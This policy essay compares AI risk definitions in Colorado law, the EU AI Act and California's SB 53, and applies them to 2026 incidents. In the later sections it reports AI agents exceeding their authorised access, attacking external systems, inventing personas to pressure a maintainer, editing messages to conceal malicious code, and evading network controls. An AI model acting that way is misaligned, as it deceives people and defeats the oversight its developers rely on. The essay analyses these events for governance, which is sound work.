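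Human review has even less effect on the tool that predicts reoffending from age, sex and criminal record. Prisoners with the highest score, 5, can't join the state's community re-entry programmes, and the corrections department says it can't change an automated score. A prisoner who disputes their score has to appeal to the county that reported the criminal history.

Under California's definition for state agencies, both systems are high-risk regardless of the review. A private company with the parole system's procedure could argue that it was exempt under the state's definition for businesses, because its staff understand the recommendation, consider other information and have authority to reject it. A regulator could test that argument by checking how often staff depart from the recommendation and whether they have to give reasons only when they do.

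## Whether the definitions reach the risks that concern safety researchers

AI safety researchers are most concerned about a fairly short list of harms. The International AI Safety Report 2026, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and backed by some thirty governments, discusses AI's role in biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. Developers use much the same list. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice, sets risk tiers for all four.

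Researchers also study models that deceive their developers, for instance by hiding a forbidden action from a monitoring system. A slower danger is that people lose influence over institutions without any attack. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments and companies serve people partly because they need people's work and cooperation, and that this incentive weakens as AI replaces both.

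### Six risks under four definitions

| Risk | Colorado: consequential decision | EU: high-risk system | SB 53: catastrophic risk | EU: systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with biological or chemical weapons | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Autonomous cyberattacks | No | No, but some possible targets must be secure | Yes, if mass harm is foreseeable | Yes |
| Loss of control | No | Only in systems with a listed use | Yes, if mass harm is foreseeable | Yes |
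| Deception of developers | No | No | Not by itself, but it can be a reportable incident | Yes, as a cause of loss of control |
| Mass persuasion | No | Only systems meant to influence votes | No | Yes |
| Gradual loss of human influence | Individual decisions only | Listed uses only | No | Arguable |

Colorado's law covers systems involved in "consequential decisions", such as those about someone's access to a job, a loan or a home. A model that explains how to grow a pathogen makes no such decision. The law's exclusions for advertising, search and product recommendations also remove most of the software that could persuade people on a large scale. The law partly addresses the last risk by letting rejected applicants ask for a human review, but only one case at a time.

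The EU AI Act's high-risk category depends on a system's intended purpose, so it is unlikely to cover a system that could help someone make nerve gas, because developers don't market software for that. The critical infrastructure entry covers AI that helps keep a power grid safe, but not AI used to attack one. The Act does require the grid's own AI system to resist attacks, which protects some possible victims. Annex III also lists systems intended to influence an election or how people vote, but not a chatbot that changes millions of people's opinions about a vaccine or a war.

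The EU AI Act's high-risk rules address loss of control more than their critics usually admit. Article 14 requires that a human overseer be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar. But the requirement applies to a tool that ranks job applicants and not to an agent that runs code on a company's servers, although the agent is much more likely to need stopping.

SB 53 covers "expert-level assistance" with weapons and autonomous attacks that lack "meaningful human oversight". In both cases, the harm must also be foreseeable and reach the law's threshold in a single incident. The law does not list mass persuasion as a way such harm could occur.

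The EU's definition of systemic risk covers the widest range of these risks, because it includes negative effects on "society as a whole" and the Code of Practice lists manipulation and loss of control. Deception fits under loss of control, since a model that hides its actions from monitors is harder to direct or shut down. It is arguable whether the definition covers a gradual loss of human influence. Such a loss is surely an effect on society, but it is not one of the Code's four named risks, and a provider could argue that it results from how thousands of organisations use AI rather than from one model's capabilities.

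A "yes" in the table means only that a developer has to assess the risk and disclose something about it. Even the disclosure can be disputed. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, complained that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not done so. California could test the complaint just by comparing what the company promised with what it published.

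### Models used only inside the company

A developer's staff may use a new model for months before customers can. Several incidents that companies disclosed in 2026 happened at this stage or during testing. In July, OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools. KQED reports that one of them was a pre-release model more capable than OpenAI's public ones. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described preliminary evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might reach the company's own "Critical" threshold for cyber capability.

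The use-based laws mostly don't cover AI models before their release. In Colorado, an AI company that ranks its own job applicants with an unreleased model is a deployer, like any other employer. If the company lets the same model write and run code on its servers, it has no duties under that law for that use. The EU AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a system goes on the market.

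It is less clear whether the EU's systemic-risk rules cover models that are used only internally. The rules bind providers that place a model on the EU market, and the Act's preamble says that a provider's purely internal use of its own model generally doesn't count if it affects nobody's rights. But the preamble also says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. A company that never releases its best model could argue that a preamble can't create a duty the articles don't contain. That argument no longer applies once the company sells the model, and few companies train such expensive models just to keep them to themselves, but the danger may be greatest in the months before the sale.

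SB 53 handles internal use best. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers a developer's own development, storage and use of a model as well as its release. The *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page from Cal OES, the state's emergency services office, quotes the law's requirement that a large frontier developer send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses.

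Quarterly summaries can show the state how a company thinks about internal risk, but they are too infrequent to warn anyone about an event in progress. The Hugging Face attack, for example, involved more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. The public learns even less than the state, because the summaries are confidential and the transparency report is due only when the developer makes the model available to others for use. Giving the model to an outside body for evaluation doesn't trigger that requirement.

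### General-purpose agents

The EU AI Act does not define an AI agent. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) calls this deliberate, since legislators wanted a definition of AI that would not need updating with each new design. In the paper's analysis, an agent's obligations depend on the field it works in, the external actions it takes and whose rights it affects. An agent that screens CVs is therefore high-risk. A coding agent built the same way mainly has to meet transparency rules, plus the EU's Cyber Resilience Act if its code ends up in certain products.

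This approach works for an agent with a fixed task but is harder to apply to one that plans its own steps. Suppose an employer gives a general office agent access to email, calendars and performance data, and a manager asks it to find €200,000 of savings in the support department. The agent compares the staff and proposes four people to dismiss. Annex III lists decisions on dismissal, but the agent's provider excluded high-risk uses in all its documents, and the manager asked only about costs.

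Article 25 can shift the provider's duties to a company that changes a system's purpose. Here, however, the agent chose the step that made the use high-risk, and software can't hold legal duties. If the manager acts on the proposal, the employer has arguably changed the purpose. But by then the agent has assessed the staff without the testing or documentation that the Act requires beforehand.

Colorado's test suits this case better because it depends on whether the output influenced an actual decision, not only on what the provider intended. The employer becomes a deployer if it relies on the proposal. However, the duty to give notice before using the technology is hard to meet, because the employer didn't know it would use the agent this way.

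Suppose that, to compare prices, the agent logs in to a supplier's system without permission. No use-based law lists this, and the damage is far too small for SB 53 to apply. The Commission proposes to treat high-risk uses as part of a general-purpose system's intended purpose unless they are excluded, but that wouldn't cover the break-in, because it isn't a listed use. If the underlying model has systemic risk, its provider should have considered such behaviour, but a different company may have built the agent. Nannini and colleagues stress that the EU regulates the model and the agent separately, with separate duties for each.

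They also conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace can't currently meet the Act's essential requirements. This is a strong restriction on hiring agents, but the requirements don't apply to agents outside the high-risk category, so that part of the Act doesn't prohibit untraceable drift in those agents.

### Harm that builds up across many small events

Suppose a popular agent performs ten million tasks a day and does something seriously harmful in one task out of a million, causing $300,000 of damage each time on average. It causes about ten such events and $3 million of damage a day. The total passes SB 53's $1 billion threshold within a year, but no single event comes close to it.

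A court could add the events together if they were connected, and agents can connect their work without being told to. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that in the Hugging Face attack about 1,200 agents found a shared message board and 700 joined in. Those actions look like one incident, but ten separate failures in ten countries do not, even if they have the same cause in the model's training. It would make sense for the law to count failures with a common cause together, because the developer can fix them together.

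Gradual loss of human influence is harder still for the definitions to cover, because there may be no damage to add up. Officials at a benefits agency might overrule its software in 12% of cases in the first year, 6% in the second and 1% in the third. The software may have improved, or the officials may have stopped reading the files, or the agency may no longer employ anyone who could decide a claim without the software. Colorado's law and the EU's high-risk rules provide safeguards for individual claims, but neither limits how much an agency may depend on its software.

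Use-based laws at least create some of the records that would reveal such a trend. A regulator with three years of an agency's review records could calculate how often officials overruled the software, then ask them to decide a sample of old cases without seeing its answers. The EU's systemic-risk rules could in principle address the wider pattern, but someone would have to show that it results from the capabilities of particular models, which seems very difficult.

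### Two incidents in 2026

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave agents a cybersecurity exercise on a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents went beyond the exercise and took 19 actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

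In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. When someone challenged the code, the model edited its earlier messages to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. AISI stressed that the model had not escaped its test environment, since it already had internet access.

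OpenAI's case began on 20 September, during a training task in which an agent was supposed to search a stored copy of the web. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the agent found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot service on the live internet. OpenAI stopped the run and paused other training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the controls it now applies from training to release.

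SB 53 defines four kinds of reportable incident. The EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report "serious incidents", which include death, serious harm to health or property, serious disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of fundamental-rights law.

| Definition | AISI's July test | OpenAI's September training run |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53: access to or theft of weights, with death or injury | Not met | Not met on the reported facts |
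| SB 53: harm from a catastrophic risk | Not met | Not met on the reported facts |
| SB 53: loss of control, with death or injury | Not met | Not met on the reported facts |
| SB 53: deceiving the developer to subvert its controls | Probably not met | Depends on undisclosed facts |
| EU: serious incident | Probably not met | Probably not met |

Neither event seems to have injured anyone, which determines most of the entries in the table. The EU entries are marked "probably" because AISI mentions some limited real-world effects in contained circumstances, and because a lawyer might argue that using fake identities to target people infringed their rights.

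The deception item does not cover the AISI case because Mythos 5 deceived a software maintainer, not the model's developer. The exception for tests doesn't apply, since it covers only evaluations designed to elicit this behaviour, and AISI was measuring hacking skill. Even if the model had deceived AISI's own staff, the item would not clearly apply, because AISI is not the developer. California could close this gap by adding "or anyone evaluating the model".

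Anthropic might also say that a model isn't really deceiving anyone if it believes its targets are characters in an exercise, but follow-up research weakens that defence. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulation. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it told the researchers, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models.

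Whether the OpenAI run meets the deception item depends on three facts. First, the agent must have acted deceptively. It got past its developer's controls in training, not in a test for such behaviour, but finding a gap in a filter isn't necessarily deceptive. That part of the definition is met if the agent disguised its traffic or misreported what it had done, but not if it simply tried an address that happened to work. Second, the event must show a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI's statement, as IANS quotes it, gives some support for this, because the company's safety case had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. Third, the research model must have used more than 10^26 operations, a figure that OpenAI has not published.

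If OpenAI had to report the event and discovered it the day it happened, the report was due by 5 October. Outsiders may never learn whether the company filed one. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that the emergency services office will publish annual summaries from January 2027, but these will contain only anonymised and aggregated information.

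### The official view

California officials do not appear to have publicly given an opinion on either event, but they have on the Hugging Face attack. Mission Local reports that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the emergency services office, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. That attack succeeded and the two later ones did much less, so the office would probably say the same about them, unless the facts OpenAI has not disclosed include deception.

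Snow's answer follows from the text, but it is hard to reconcile with how supporters presented the bill. A California State Senate press release gave "major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control" as examples of incidents companies would have to report. The release did not mention that most kinds of incident count only after a death, an injury or a catastrophe. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the broader bill that Newsom vetoed, now considers the narrower coverage a mistake.

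OpenAI has moved in the same direction. It had opposed SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*), but in August it asked for the law to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The federal government is less interested. President Trump said the US would not be "putting on brakes" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

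The simplest amendment would make a developer report whenever its model gains access to someone else's computer system, or seriously tries to, without authorisation from its developer or user. The Hugging Face attack and the AISI test would both qualify without any argument about catastrophe. Aviation regulators collect reports of near misses for the same reason, so that they can act before a crash. The rule could produce too many reports, because an agent that tries a wrong password has also attempted unauthorised access. The state would need to exclude trivial cases, which would give lawyers another standard to dispute. Even so, a few hundred unnecessary reports would do less harm than missing one serious incident.

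### Present harm and catastrophic harm

The table supports the complaint that use-based laws miss the gravest risks. Colorado spent two years arguing over a law that would not have affected any of the 2026 incidents. Someone who thinks AI could kill thousands of people can reasonably ask why lawmakers dealt first with letters to rejected applicants. But the applicants' problem is real too, and Colorado never presented the law as protection against catastrophe. The complaint is fairer against anyone who says a state has "regulated AI" because it passed such a law.

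People who worry about present harm also have a strong case. SB 53 does nothing for the Californians whose legitimate unemployment claims the state paused after using fraud-scoring software. No frontier model has yet caused a disaster on the scale SB 53 covers, while scoring software has already harmed identifiable people in documented cases. Legislatures also have limited time, and the EU's timetable suggests that protections against present harm are the ones delayed when deadlines slip. The EU's rules for models with systemic risk already apply, but its rules for high-risk hiring tools do not yet.

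The 2026 incidents weaken the suggestion in this argument that loss of control is science fiction, but they don't show that a catastrophe is likely. UK AISI warns that it observed a small number of events under very specific conditions and cannot say how often they would occur elsewhere. Its October follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), still treats the episode as a serious failure of the model's alignment, not just a fault in the test.

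It seems best to accept that high-risk laws and frontier laws address different problems. A single definition would have to cover both a spreadsheet-like scoring tool and a model that can attack a company, and the duties would then fit neither. The EU puts both definitions in one statute but in separate chapters. This division leaves a gap when an agent does real damage that is too small for a frontier law to cover and is not being used for any purpose on a high-risk list, as in the Hugging Face attack.

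Some safeguards could help with both biased agents and agents that disobey instructions. The EU's high-risk rules require systems to log events automatically and allow humans to intervene. Nannini and colleagues want agent providers to begin with a full inventory of an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. An employer with such an inventory for its hiring agent could check which applicants the agent rejected, and could also notice if it had emailed a stranger or opened an account nobody asked for. They also recommend enforcing an agent's access rights outside the model itself, which limits the damage in both cases.

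The AISI test suggests that human oversight has limits. The institute had no monitoring designed for the exercise, so it noticed the problem through general network monitoring, after the model had been active for days. A human reviewer then stopped the malicious code, but AISI thought the margin was narrow in several cases. Reviewers of hiring software often follow a biased recommendation, and there is little reason to expect someone approving an agent's two-hundredth request of the day to be more alert. Records of a model's reasoning also have limits, since Järviniemi and colleagues warn that invalid justifications can make monitoring harder. Logs of an agent's actions are more dependable, and both discrimination lawyers and safety researchers could use them.
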